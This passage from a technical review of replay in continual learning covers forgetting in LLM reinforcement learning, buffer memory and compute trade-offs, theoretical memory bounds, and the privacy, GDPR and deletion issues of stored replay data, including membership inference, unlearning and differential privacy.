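To show that the changing data cause forgetting, Shen and colleagues saved the successful answers from reinforcement-learning runs. They trained fresh copies of the model on these answers by supervised learning, either in their original order or shuffled. On coding problems, a 3-billion-parameter Llama solved 53.2% when trained in the original order and 57.0% when trained in shuffled order. The order mattered less in some other settings. The original order gave higher final accuracy in two of the six settings, but it produced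 more forgetting in all six.

Shuffling is impossible in a live run because later answers do not exist yet, so replay is the practical alternative. The method stores correct answers as the model finds them and adds their next-token loss, with a weight of 0.1, to the usual objective. It favours questions the model rarely gets right and waits before replaying the same question.

The table shows some of the results, first without replay and then with it. "One try" is the chance that a single answer is correct, and "64 tries" is the chance that at least one of 64 answers is correct. Forgetting is the drop, in percentage points, from the model's best success rate on a question during training to its final rate, averaged over questions.

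| Problems and model | One try | 64 tries | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles, Qwen2.5-3B | 93.4 → 96.6 | 98.0 → 100 | 5.7 → 2.4 |
| Cryptarithms, Qwen2.5-3B | 31.8 → 58.6 | 31.8 → 59.4 | 0.2 → 1.7 |
| Mathematics, Llama3.2-3B | 19.7 → 19.9 | 42.7 → 57.8 | 7.7 → 1.7 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 34.4 → 41.3 | 68.8 → 75.5 | 17.5 → 4.5 |
| Coding, Llama3.2-3B | 60.5 → 59.6 | 69.8 → 77.9 | 9.1 → 6.6 |

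Replay helped most when models had 64 tries at each problem, improving results for all eight tested combinations of model and problem type. Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to make a model more reliable on some problems while it loses the ability to solve others even occasionally. On cryptarithms (sums with letters in place of digits), the model without replay largely stopped improving within 150 steps because it had run out of questions that gave a usable training signal. Its forgetting score was low only because it had learned so little.

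A KL penalty towards the original model works less well than replay in long reinforcement-learning runs, although it worked very well in Marek and colleagues' finetuning tests. In those tests, everything worth preserving was already in the original model. In a long reinforcement-learning run, the model learns many of the skills at risk during the run itself, and the penalty can pull it away from them. The penalty also did not consistently prevent collapse at high learning rates, whereas replay did in the mathematics tests. On coding, where the original model could already solve most problems within 64 tries, the KL penalty preserved most of that ability.

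The largest model in these experiments had 8 billion parameters. *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found a similar benefit in a related kind of post-training, in which a student model learns from several expert teachers in turn. Replay reduced the loss of earlier skills from 7.4 to 4.1 points. Not every stage damaged earlier skills, since training on mathematics after logic left one of the logic scores close to the logic expert's even without replay.

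### Replay in released models

At least one developer's 2026 report describes replay explicitly. Drayson (2026), in *Jupiter-N Technical Report*, explains how Locai Labs adapted Nemotron 3 Super, an open model with 120 billion parameters, to Welsh, British culture and computer-terminal tasks. NVIDIA had published Nemotron's training data, so the team could combine real and generated replay:

- 15,000 conversations from Nemotron's original post-training data
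- 8,200 new answers that Nemotron generated to chat and instruction prompts
- 2,060 longer examples of Nemotron's reasoning

Together these make up 22% of the training examples but just under 10% of the tokens, because the terminal tasks are very long. A replay fraction therefore means little unless the report also says whether it is measured in examples or tokens.

The finished model matched or slightly exceeded Nemotron on grade-school mathematics and general instruction following, and its score on terminal tasks rose from 43.6% to 52.7%. These results are encouraging for replay at a large scale, but they compare the finished model only with the original. Drayson also used LoRA and a low learning rate, which may have limited the forgetting. The team chose the mixture by experimenting on a related 4-billion-parameter model.

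Other developers describe their methods differently. *Ruyi2 Technical Report* (2026) credits gradually lowering the learning rate with preventing forgetting when training shifts towards science, code and reasoning. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes continued pretraining of Kimi K2.5, a large open-weight model, on a mix dominated by code. Any general text in such a mix would act as replay, whatever it was called, so the number of reports that use the word is a poor measure of how common the practice is.

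## Setting the memory and compute budget

Replay requires storage and extra training, and the two can be set almost independently. A training step with 256 replayed images requires the same computation whether the buffer holds a thousand images or a million.

### Whether a generator saves memory

A CIFAR-100 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three one-byte colour values each, so it takes 3,072 bytes. In the 2022 comparison by van de Ven and colleagues, the buffer held 100 images for each of 100 classes:

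100 × 100 × 3,072 bytes = 30.7 MB

This is a fifth of the training set. On MNIST, where a greyscale image takes 784 bytes, the same allowance takes up 0.78 MB and is 1.7% of the data. An allowance of 100 images per class can therefore be a large or a small share of the data.

The generative methods needed no buffer but used up to three times as many parameters. A fully connected layer from 2,000 units to 2,000 has about 4 million parameters, or 16 MB at four bytes each, enough to store 5,200 CIFAR-100 images. The table gives the total size of all the layers in the published architectures, including the classifier (27 MB for CIFAR-100 and 1.9 MB for MNIST), and repeats the class-incremental accuracies.

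| Method | CIFAR-100 memory | Accuracy | MNIST memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience replay | 57 MB | 37.6% | 2.7 MB | 88.8% |
| Brain-inspired replay | 53 MB | 25.8% | 4.3 MB | 94.4% |
| Plain generative replay | 80 MB | 9.7% | 6.2 MB | 90.4% |
| Generative classifier | 74 MB | 46.8% | 6.0 MB | 93.8% |

Generating images instead of storing them saved almost no memory. The separate generator in plain generative replay adds 54 MB on CIFAR-100, enough to store about 175 real images per class. On MNIST it adds 4.3 MB, more than five times the size of the buffer. Brain-inspired replay merges the generator into the classifier and adds 27 MB on CIFAR-100, slightly less than the buffer, but its accuracy is 12 points lower. During training, both methods also need a frozen copy of their networks, which roughly doubles these figures.

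One advantage of a generator on long sequences is that its size can stay fixed, while a buffer with a quota per class keeps growing. But a generator of fixed size may get worse as tasks accumulate, as the test on 100 permuted tasks suggested. The generative classifier also grows, by 0.72 MB for each new class on CIFAR-100, which is enough space to store 235 images.

### Larger images and compression

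An activation can take more space than the image it came from. In the CIFAR-100 network, the convolutional layers turn each image into 1,024 numbers. At 32 bits each, these take 4,096 bytes, a third more than the image. The table compares this case with a 224 × 224 colour image in a standard 18-layer residual network, whose last stage produces 25,088 numbers.

| What the buffer holds | 32 × 32 image | 224 × 224 image |
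|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 3,072 bytes | 150,528 bytes |
| Activation, 32 bits per number | 4,096 bytes | 100,352 bytes |
| Activation, 8 bits per number | 1,024 bytes | 25,088 bytes |
| Activation with REMIND's compression | – | about 1,570 bytes |

For the larger image, even the uncompressed activation is smaller than the raw pixels. But if JPEG shrinks that image tenfold, it takes about 15,000 bytes, which is less than the 8-bit activation but still almost ten times as much as REMIND's version.

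In theory, generators also compare better with stored images when the images are larger. The Stable Diffusion model that Jodelet and colleagues used for replay has 860 million parameters, or 3.4 GB at four bytes each. The same space would hold 1.1 million CIFAR-100 images, more than twenty times the training set, but only about 23,000 raw images at 224 × 224. With 1,000 classes, the model takes up as much memory as about 23 raw images per class, or about 230 JPEGs per class.

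### How accuracy grows with the buffer

Accuracy tends to rise with the logarithm of buffer size, so each doubling adds a similar number of points until accuracy approaches that of joint training. In Buzzega and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, experience replay gained about 10 points per doubling between 200 and 500 images, and about 7 per doubling between 500 and 5,120. Yanowsky and Weinshall's results with random buffers on CIFAR-100 show a gain of just over 5 points per doubling from 100 images to 2,000. The gains shrink as accuracy nears the joint-training level. On MNIST, Verwimp and colleagues gained 9 points by doubling the buffer from 100 images to 200, but only 3 by doubling it from 500 to 1,000.

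The last few points of accuracy therefore take a lot of storage. With 5,120 stored images, experience replay on CIFAR-10 was still about 10 points below joint training. At 7 points per doubling, closing that gap would take about 12,700 images, a quarter of the training set, and probably more because the gains shrink. A sensible way to choose a buffer size is to test two or three small buffers, calculate the gain per doubling, and stop when the next doubling would gain too little to justify the extra storage.

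Larger buffers can also lower accuracy on the newest task. In *Understanding the Role of Rehearsal Scale in Continual Learning*, He, Bai and Yang (2026) varied the buffer on CIFAR-100 from 2,000 to 10,000 images. Accuracy on the newest task fell from 84.6% to 80.2% with iCaRL and from 73.3% to 60.6% with CSReL, a more recent replay method. With FOSTER, another recent method, it rose from 79.5% to 84.7% at 4,000 images and then fell to 83.1%.

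With little replay, a model is biased towards the newest classes, which inflates its accuracy on them. A larger buffer removes some of that inflation, so a drop in accuracy on the newest classes isn't necessarily a fault. The buffer is too large, or the replay weight too high, only if the accuracy lost on the new task outweighs the accuracy gained on the old ones.

### Dividing memory between the buffer and the network

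Memory not used for the buffer could go to a larger network. In *Theoretical Insights into Overparameterized Models in Multi-Task and Replay-Based Continual Learning*, Banayeeanzade, Soltanolkotabi and Rostami (2024) tested this by dividing a fixed budget between the two. At a buffer share of 100%, the buffer held a tenth of the training set. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-100, the bird dataset CUB-200 and Permuted MNIST.

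| Buffer share | Network share | CIFAR-100 | CUB-200 | Permuted MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | under 1% | 56.6 | 87.6 | 32.8 |
| 80% | 20% | 70.6 | 84.1 | 82.9 |
| 60% | 40% | 71.9 | 88.5 | 87.7 |
| 40% | 60% | 66.3 | 92.0 | 88.8 |
| 20% | 80% | 67.4 | 91.7 | 88.2 |
| 0% | 100% | 63.8 | 75.8 | 68.2 |

A mixture was best every time, and giving the buffer 40% to 60% of the budget was a safe choice. On CUB-200 and Permuted MNIST, even 20% came within a point of the best result. These are probably task-incremental scores, because the accompanying CIFAR-100 experiments gave each task its own output layer. In class-incremental learning the best buffer share may be larger, since the network needs old examples to learn the boundaries between tasks.

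Banayeeanzade and colleagues also derived exact formulas for a linear model. They assume two tasks with n noise-free examples each, inputs drawn from a standard Gaussian, and more parameters (p) than training examples. The best weights for the tasks are w₁ and w₂, of equal length. After the first task, the learner keeps m examples, then fits them and the new data exactly, starting again from zero weights. The expected forgetting is:

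F = (n/p) [1 + m/(p − n − m − 1)] ‖w₁ − w₂‖² − (m/p) ‖w₁‖²

Suppose n is 1,000, ‖w₁‖² is 1 and ‖w₁ − w₂‖² is 0.5, so the tasks are fairly similar. With 3,000 parameters, a buffer of 500 examples reduces forgetting from 0.167 to 0.056. With 30,000 parameters, forgetting is only 0.017 without a buffer, so a buffer can help much less.

In this model, the larger network forgets less partly because it learns less, so the result is not clear evidence for using larger networks. The expected error after training on one task alone is 1 − n/p, which is 0.67 with 3,000 parameters and 0.97 with 30,000. An error of 1 means the model has learned nothing. Larger neural networks usually learn better, so the results in the table are better evidence than the formula. Banayeeanzade and colleagues did find that in neural networks trained on CIFAR-100, forgetting shrinks and the buffer matters less as the network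 gets wider.

An analysis by He and colleagues covers a similar linear model with more tasks and some noise. They assume Gaussian inputs, tasks of equal size and noise, and training that continues until the model fits every example exactly. When the model has many more parameters than the total number of new and stored examples, adding examples helps with the new task if tasks are similar and noise is low. As the total approaches the number of parameters, the model can barely fit every example, and noise has a much larger effect. With 3,000 parameters, 1,000 new examples, eight tasks and little noise, they put the point at which storing more examples stops helping with the new task near 1,000 stored examples.

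Their formula for models with fewer parameters than examples is doubtful. When there is no noise, it gives zero error on the new task no matter how much the tasks differ. But if a model has a single parameter whose best value is 0 for the old task and 1 for the new one, a least-squares fit to equal amounts of data from both tasks puts it near 0.5, so the error on the new task isn't zero. The experiments on real networks don't depend on this formula.

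### What replay costs in training

If each step pairs the new batch with an equal number of replayed examples, the work per step roughly doubles and then stays the same however many tasks there are. Retraining on all the data after each task gets more expensive every time. Let one unit be the cost of training on one task's data. For T tasks of equal size:

replay = 2T − 1

full retraining after every task = T(T + 1)/2

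| Tasks | Replay | Full retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 9 | 15 |
| 10 | 19 | 55 |
| 100 | 199 | 5,050 |

Retraining less often narrows the gap considerably. Over 100 tasks, a full retraining after every tenth task takes 550 units of compute, which may be acceptable if the new abilities aren't needed immediately.

Doubling the batch size by adding replayed examples doesn't always double the training time, because hardware processes larger batches more efficiently. In Chaudhry and colleagues' test, the time rose by only a third. Smaller replay batches reduce training time further, and language models often need old text to make up only 1% to 10% of the training mix.

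Replaying a fixed number of examples per step gives each old example less training as the buffer grows. Van de Ven and colleagues trained for 5,000 steps per CIFAR-100 task with 256 replayed images per step, or 1.28 million draws from the buffer per task. During the second task, the buffer held 1,000 images, so the network saw each one about 1,280 times. During the tenth, it held 9,000, and the network saw each one about 142 times. That is still plenty, but with a much larger buffer or fewer steps, the number of training steps would limit replay before storage did.

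Distillation adds a forward pass through the old network. DER++ avoids this by storing the old network's raw scores. For 100 classes, these take 400 bytes per image, which increases storage by 13% over the image alone. Storing scores is far less practical for language models. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the scores for a single position would take 256 KB at 16 bits each, so it is usually better to keep the old model and recompute them.

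Generative replay is the most expensive in computation. Let one unit now be a forward pass of one batch through the classifier, and assume that a full training step costs three units, as is usual, and that the encoder and decoder of the variational autoencoder each cost about as much as the classifier. This is roughly true of the MNIST networks. Each step then costs:

- 3 units for sequential training
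- 6 units for experience replay, which trains the classifier on two batches
- about 20 units for plain generative replay: 6 to train the classifier, 12 to train the generator on the same two batches, 1 to generate the old images and 1 to label them

A diffusion model increases the compute needed for sampling much further, because each denoising step is a pass through the whole generator. With 100 denoising steps, producing one replay batch takes 100 generator passes, while training the generator on two batches takes the equivalent of six. Generating the old images once per task and reusing them avoids most of this compute. On the tenth CIFAR-100 task, generating 500 images for each of the 90 old classes would require 45,000 images instead of 1.28 million, though storing them would take 138 MB until training ended.

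### When compute is the limit

Most continual learning benchmarks limit storage but don't limit computation. *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning* (Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) argues that real systems usually have ample storage and limited computation. At 2023 cloud prices, storing CLEAR, a large image benchmark for continual learning, cost at most 6 cents a month. One training run on it cost about $100, as much as storing it for over 130 years.

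They therefore let every method keep all past data but fixed the number of training steps, with fewer steps for methods that needed extra computation. Their largest test started with a network pretrained on the 1.2 million images of ImageNet and added another 1.2 million images from 1,000 new classes, in 20 stages. Each stage allowed 400 steps of 1,500 images, or 600,000 images in all, which was between a quarter and a half of the data stored by then. A second test used photographs of landmarks in the order people had uploaded them.

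None of the elaborate methods consistently beat plain replay, which drew equal numbers of stored images from each class and trained on them with the ordinary loss:

- **Choosing what to replay.** Class-balanced sampling beat uniform sampling by 2.5 points when new images arrived in random order, and the low-cost rules were otherwise close, except for training only on the newest data, which led to severe forgetting. Selection by clustering, the best of the expensive rules, did considerably worse than uniform sampling because it used up half the budget.
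- **Distillation.** The best distillation methods came within about a point of plain replay on ImageNet, at 64.0% against 64.9% when new classes arrived in sequence. On landmarks, the score was 26.4% against 35.7%.
- **Correcting the output layer.** These methods cost almost nothing extra and sometimes helped in the first few stages, but plain replay caught up.

More computation reduced how far distillation trailed plain replay on landmarks, from 11.4 points with 40 steps per stage to 3.9 points with 400. The result also held when Prabhu and colleagues divided the stream into 50 or 200 stages with the same total budget.

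The compute accounting put distillation at a slight disadvantage. It counted the extra forward pass as half a training step, which left distillation with 267 of the 400 steps. The more usual estimate of a third would have left 300. Those 33 steps could explain a one-point difference on ImageNet, but are unlikely to explain the nine-point gap on landmarks.

The bigger limitation is that every method had access to all the old data. Distillation and bias correction mainly make up for a small buffer, so they had less to compensate for here. ER-ACE's loss, for example, became almost identical to the ordinary one. The results are therefore consistent with DER++'s 20-point lead over experience replay with 200 stored images. They also show that a team with plenty of storage should use its compute for more steps of plain replay before trying anything more complicated.

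Training only the output layer also saves computation, but how well it works depends on the quality of the pretrained network. With ImageNet pretraining, it finished 23.7 points behind training the whole network, even with three times as many steps. The gap shrank to 9.5 points with a network also pretrained on a billion Instagram images. Training only the output layer of this stronger network also beat training all of the weaker one, by 8.1 points on average.

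### What theory says about the minimum memory

Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, ask what a learner needs to never forget. For each task, they consider the set of all weights that meet some standard, such as an error below a chosen limit. A learner that never forgets must always find weights that belong to the sets of all tasks so far.

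Suppose a model has one weight, the first task accepts any value from 0 to 10, and the second accepts any value from 8 to 12. A learner that stores only its first answer, say 5, can't determine that 9 would suit both tasks. It has to store the whole range, because a later task could rule out any part of it. In their theorem, "perfect memory" means keeping at least one example of every distinct kind of solution that remains possible. This doesn't require keeping all the data, and here the two endpoints are enough.

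The theorem assumes that future tasks can be almost anything, so any of the remaining solutions could be the only one that works for some sequence of tasks. Knoblauch and colleagues use it to explain why replay beats regularisation. Stored examples show approximately which weights still work, while a regulariser such as EWC has to assume that these weights form a region of a particular shape around a single solution.

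They prove in their second theorem that finding suitable weights is NP-hard, so an efficient method that works in every case is unlikely to exist. The theorem requires the sets of acceptable weights to be at least as varied as polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides. Their example is a linear model, but the difficulty in that case depends on how the learner stores its information. If it keeps all the data, it only has to solve a list of linear inequalities, which can be done efficiently. Worst-case hardness is also weak evidence about typical networks, since gradient descent routinely solves problems that look intractable in theory.

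*The Ideal Continual Learner* (Peng, Giampouras and Vidal, 2023) avoids the hardness result by assuming that some set of model parameters is optimal for every task. Minimising the joint loss then solves all the tasks, whatever positive weight each task gets in the loss. In practice, the weighting of old and new data matters, which suggests that real training doesn't meet this assumption exactly.

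For linear regression, Peng and colleagues show how to avoid forgetting without storing examples. The learner keeps one solution and a list of the directions in which that solution can still move without harming any earlier task. Each new task can only shorten the list, so storage never grows, but it starts out large. With 1,000 parameters and 100 independent examples per task, the list takes 900,000 numbers after the first task, while the examples' inputs take only 100,000. The two are equal after five tasks, and the list saves space only after that.

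A shared solution doesn't guarantee small memory for other kinds of model. Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022), in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*, also assume that one rule fits every task, and they allow unlimited examples while a task is present. They prove that for some families of rules, a learner that meets each task once needs memory of at least the order of:

k × d × b / ε bits

Here k is the number of tasks, d measures how flexible the family is (its VC dimension), b is the number of bits per example and ε is the error allowed on each task. Writing down a single rule takes only about d × b bits. The bound is close to the memory needed to store a separate training set for every task, so in the worst case no method can use much less memory than a large buffer. Chen and colleagues add that the earlier argument by Knoblauch and colleagues gives a bound of only d × b, which doesn't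 grow with the number of tasks.

The proof uses a sequence of tasks in which the last task depends on details of one earlier task. The learner can't tell in advance which task that will be, so it has to remember the details of every earlier task. Real tasks often have much more in common, and the theorem doesn't establish how much memory they need.

A learner needs much less memory if it can go through the whole sequence of tasks several times. With c passes, Chen and colleagues give an algorithm that needs about (k/ε)^(2/c) × d × b bits, apart from logarithmic factors that may be large. For 100 tasks and an allowed error of 1%, and leaving out those factors, that is 10,000 × d × b bits for two passes, 100 × d × b for four and 10 × d × b for eight. The algorithm combines several rules by majority vote, and the saving disappears if the learner must output a single rule from the original family.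 Each pass uses fresh data from every task, which a buffer can't supply. A robot that regularly returns to the same places gets such data, so it may need a much smaller buffer than one that visits each place only once.

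## Privacy and deletion of replayed data

Storing old examples for replay can create a privacy risk if they are medical scans, voice recordings or private messages. The memory buffer keeps identifiable records long after their first use, and an intruder or a careless employee can reach them there. Replay also trains the network on the same few records many times, so it can memorise them and reveal something about them to people who never see the buffer.

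In federated learning, hospitals, phones or other participants train a shared model by exchanging model updates instead of raw data, and each may keep its own replay buffer. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review of the field, singles out replay among the common remedies for forgetting for introducing a new vulnerability, and notes that there are still few defences against leaks from the buffer. Anyone who can alter the replayed data can also make the model forget.

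### How repetition exposes a record

The usual test of exposure is membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a particular record was in the training data. A simple attack checks whether the model's loss on the record is unusually low. If the model was trained only on patients with a certain disease, an attacker who learns that a person's record was in the training data also learns their diagnosis.

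Forgetting normally gives old records some protection. In *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) added artificial records to training data, later removed them, and measured how quickly they became harder to detect. In one test, they trained a speech-recognition model on data containing 20 copies of each made-up secret. Within 10,000 training steps after the copies were removed, the secrets became about 330 times harder to guess.

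An ImageNet classifier forgot images more slowly when it had seen them repeatedly. The attack's precision took about 20,000 steps to fall below 70% for inserted images the classifier had seen ten times, but was below 70% within 200 steps for images it had seen once.

A record in the buffer stays in use, so it loses this protection. In the Split CIFAR-100 set-up from the previous section, training used each stored image about 1,280 times during the second task alone. Jagielski and colleagues did not test replay, but their results suggest that so much repetition is risky. Replay also means that a buffered record was used recently, and *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) found that samples from later in training tend to be more vulnerable.

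Some records also require more memorising than others. Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues (2025), in *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?*, use this score for an example i:

memorisation(i) = P(correct on i, trained with i) − P(correct on i, trained without i)

A model classifies some images correctly only if it has trained on them. This is typical of mislabelled or very unusual images. On Split CIFAR-100, accuracy on such images dropped sharply within two tasks when the buffer held 500 images, but stayed high when the network could replay all the old data.

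Kozal and colleagues also found that storing examples with high estimated scores improves accuracy if the buffer is large. This puts accuracy in conflict with privacy, since Jagielski and colleagues found that hard examples stay detectable for longer. In a medical buffer, the most useful records could be those of patients with rare conditions.

*Code Division Modulation Layers Against Forgetting and Inference in Continual Gait Identification* (2026) reports a contrary result for a system that recognises people by their walk. Membership inference became slightly less successful as the replay share rose from zero to 10% and then 30%, which the paper attributes to the network processing more data. More data generally reduces overfitting for every record, but the repetition affects only the buffered ones. A system could therefore become safer on average while the people in its buffer become more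 exposed. A better test would attack buffered and discarded records from the same task separately.

### Legal limits on keeping records

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people. Three of its rules bear directly on replay:

- Storage limitation (Article 5) allows an organisation to keep data in identifiable form for "no longer than is necessary" for its purpose, with some extra room for research and archives.
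- Purpose limitation (also Article 5) forbids using data in ways incompatible with the reason for collecting them. A hospital that has to keep scans for patient care can't assume that it may also replay them.
- The right to erasure (Article 17) lets people have their data erased in certain cases, such as when the organisation no longer needs the data, or when the person withdraws consent and no other legal basis applies. Exceptions include legal duties to keep records and research that erasure would seriously impair. Under Article 12, the organisation normally has a month to report what it has done.

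Preventing forgetting may be a legitimate reason to keep some records, but the organisation has to show that it needs them. A buffer with no expiry date is hard to justify, especially if a smaller buffer or a set of class averages would work nearly as well.

Health data get extra protection under the GDPR. Article 9 prohibits processing them without a specific ground, such as explicit consent or medical care. Replacing names with codes doesn't exempt the data from the GDPR if the organisation can still link the codes to people.

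In the United States, by contrast, the privacy rule under the health-insurance law HIPAA lets patients request corrections but gives them no general right to erasure. It leaves retention periods for medical records mostly to state law. It does not restrict de-identified data. A hospital can de-identify records by removing 18 listed kinds of identifier, including full-face photographs and voiceprints, or by having an expert determine that the risk of identification is very small.

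The GDPR's right to erasure does not mention trained models. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. It counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it is insignificant, which is harder to demonstrate when the model has replayed a record many times.

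### Handling a deletion request

Suppose a patient successfully asks a hospital to erase a scan that is in the replay buffer. The hospital then has to do the following:

1. Find every copy, including backups, stored activations and saved logits. In federated learning, other participants may also hold copies.
2. Correct any class averages while the scan is still available.
3. Erase the copies, and fill the empty slot with a record the hospital may still keep.
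4. Remove the scan's influence from the classifier.
5. Remove its influence from the generator, if there is one, and discard stored samples and frozen network copies made after the scan entered training.

The second step is easy if the feature extractor f is frozen. For a class with n records and mean μ, removing record x gives:

μ_new = (nμ − f(x)) / (n − 1)

Removing a record's contribution from a class mean gives exactly the mean the class would have had without that record. Classifiers that use only class means therefore have a large advantage when deletion requests are common.

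The last two steps are much harder. The strict standard, exact unlearning, requires the resulting model to have the same probability distribution as one trained without the deleted data. Retraining from scratch achieves this, but a continual learner has usually discarded most of its old data. The best-known shortcut divides the training set into parts, trains a model on each, and retrains only the model affected by a deletion. Özdenizci, Rueckert and Legenstein (2025) point out in *Privacy-Aware Lifelong Learning* that this shortcut fails for the same reason.

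Restoring an old checkpoint only partly solves the problem. If the scan arrived in the third of ten tasks, the hospital can go back to the model saved after the second, but it then has to relearn the other eight tasks from whatever remains in the buffer. A team that already trains a new network from scratch on the buffer, as GDumb does, can delete the record and train again.

Samples already replayed also complicate deletion, because a generator passes what it learned from the scan to its successors, and classifiers have trained on its output. DER++ has a similar weakness, because it may have saved logits for other patients' scans from a network that had trained on the deleted one. Replaying those logits could pass on a trace of the deleted scan.

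Özdenizci and colleagues' method gives each task a sparse set of weights within one network, and later tasks can reuse earlier weights. To delete a task, the method resets the weights trained on that task, then uses replay to retrain any that the remaining tasks need. It works only in task-incremental learning and removes whole tasks, not single records. The claim that the deletion is exact seems too strong when tasks share weights, because the later tasks' own weights stay in place even though they were trained alongside weights shaped by the deleted data.

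Approximate unlearning changes the existing model instead of retraining it, and later training can undo the effect. Adhikari, Kumaravelu and Srijith (2025), in *An Unlearning Framework for Continual Learning*, combined six such methods with DER++ and ran a sequence of learning and deletion requests on 20 Tiny ImageNet tasks. They found two problems:

- Deleting one task sharply reduced accuracy on others. Replay partly restored it when the next task arrived.
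- A deleted task could come back. With five of the six methods, accuracy on it recovered during later learning, even though its samples had left the buffer.

Adhikari and colleagues attribute the recovery to new tasks that resembled the deleted one. The recovery therefore doesn't prove that the model still held anyone's personal data, since a network can relearn what cats look like from other people's photos. Nor is low accuracy on a deleted task proof that the data are gone. A membership test on the deleted record is more relevant, and it must be run before the last copy is erased.

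*Robust Continual Unlearning against Knowledge Erosion and Forgetting Reversal* (2026) addresses a similar problem with repeated deletion requests, where a later deletion can make previously forgotten samples recognisable again. Some deletion methods also need a buffer. *BID-LoRA* (2026), for example, stores at least 10% of the data it is meant to retain, so that removing some classes does not damage the rest. Deleting one person's data may therefore depend on storing other people's records.

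### Whether generated replay solves the problem

Generative replay removes the need to store originals, but the generator learned from them and may reproduce some. In 2021 Carlini and colleagues extracted 604 memorised passages from the language model GPT-2, some of which contained names, phone numbers and email addresses. In 2023 another team led by Carlini extracted close copies of about 100 training images from Stable Diffusion. They had searched for the 350,000 most duplicated images in its training data, so the success rate was low even among likely targets.

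These rates are a poor guide to how much a generator trained on a hospital's own scans would memorise. It would have far fewer training images and might process each one hundreds of times, which makes memorisation more likely. Better generators may also be riskier. Carlini and colleagues found diffusion models much less private than GANs. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* raises a similar concern about DDDR, a federated method that replays high-quality generated images. DDDR achieved the largest accuracy gains, but the fidelity of its images may not protect against attempts to reconstruct the data, so the review recommends adding explicit privacy defences.

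Stored activations are not anonymous. Dosovitskiy and Brox showed in 2016 that a second network could recover an image's colours and rough outlines from the upper layers of a classifier. In 2023 Morris and colleagues recovered 92% of short texts exactly from their embeddings, the vectors that represent them in many search systems. Buffers that keep a feature vector for every position in an image probably reveal more than class averages do. Even an average offers no protection for a class with one member, because the average is that person's feature vector.

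### Differential privacy and its cost

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect what a system releases. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one record. A randomised training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results:

P(A(D) in S) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) in S) + δ

A smaller ε means stronger protection. Suppose an attacker starts with even odds that a record was in the training data, and δ is small enough to ignore. With ε = 1, the attacker can become at most 73% certain that it was. With ε = 8, the limit is 99.97%, which guarantees very little, though real attacks usually fall well short of the limit.

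DP-SGD, the standard method for differentially private training, limits the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise to the sum. Each further use of a record normally uses up more of the privacy budget, which makes replay hard to combine with DP-SGD. *Lifelong DP* (2022) keeps old datasets fixed and separate in memory, so that each record incurs only one privacy loss across all tasks. This protects the released model but not the buffer, which still holds the original records.

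A private generator avoids both problems. Once it has been trained with differential privacy, the system can generate and replay any number of samples without weakening the privacy guarantee. Farquhar and Gal proposed this in *Differentially Private Continual Learning* (2019) for institutions, such as hospitals, that may have to delete patient data. The noise added during training makes it hard to produce useful samples, and early tests used only simple datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10.

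Adding noise to protect privacy works better when there are more samples. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) generates replay from a noisy covariance matrix instead of a trained image generator. With 600 samples and ε = 8, the noise barely changed the main directions in the data, and a membership attack did no better than chance. One record can shift the released statistics by up to 2/n, where n is the number of samples. This maximum shift is 30 times larger with 20 samples than with 600, and the noise needed to hide it would obscure the useful information.

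Tobaben, Alrawajfeh and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Leakage via Output Label Space and Differentially Private Continual Learning*, avoid replay altogether. They start from a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which they treat as public data, and test two methods:

- Class sums add up the feature vectors in each class, scaled to length 1, and add noise to the total. The model assigns a new image to the class whose sum points in the most similar direction.
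- Separate adapters train a small set of extra weights for each task with DP-SGD. The model chooses the class with the highest score from any adapter.

The table gives final class-incremental accuracy in per cent after ten tasks. "None" means training without differential privacy, and joint training uses one adapter for all the data.

| Method | CIFAR-100, ε = 1 | CIFAR-100, ε = 8 | CIFAR-100, none | ImageNet-R, ε = 1 | ImageNet-R, ε = 8 | ImageNet-R, none |
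|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class sums | 72.8 | 78.9 | 79.0 | 13.0 | 46.2 | 56.3 |
| Separate adapters | 79.8 | 85.3 | 79.4 | 33.2 | 64.9 | 74.3 |
| Joint training | 86.1 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 56.6 | 73.8 | 78.2 |

Privacy protection lowers the class sums' score by at most about six points on CIFAR-100, but by 43 points on ImageNet-R under the strict setting. ImageNet-R has between 41 and 334 training images per class, compared with 500 for CIFAR-100, so the same noise hides more of the signal. The adapters scored low on CIFAR-100 without privacy protection because their results varied widely between runs, as some adapters were overconfident about classes they had never seen.

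Because the pretraining classes overlap with both test sets, unfamiliar images, such as those from a rare type of scanner, could lose more accuracy.

Both methods beat Desai and colleagues' private buffer method at ε = 1 and ε = 8, even though that method stored 50 images per class on CIFAR-100. This is weaker evidence against replay than it looks, because the buffer method corrects gradients in the same way as A-GEM, which does poorly in class-incremental learning even without noise. A comparison with private experience replay would be fairer.

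The list of classes can leak information too. If a hospital's model gains the label "type 2" because one patient has that diagnosis, anyone who sees the new label learns that such a patient was in the data, however private the weights are. Tobaben and colleagues offer two remedies:

- Add a class only if a noisy count of its records is high enough. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁷, this drops classes with fewer than 13 records at least 99% of the time, so the model can't learn very rare diseases.
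- Use a public list of labels, such as a standard catalogue of diagnoses. The class sums in the table do something similar by adding noise to all 100 classes at every task. On CIFAR-100 with ε = 1, using the noisy count instead raised accuracy to 78.4%.

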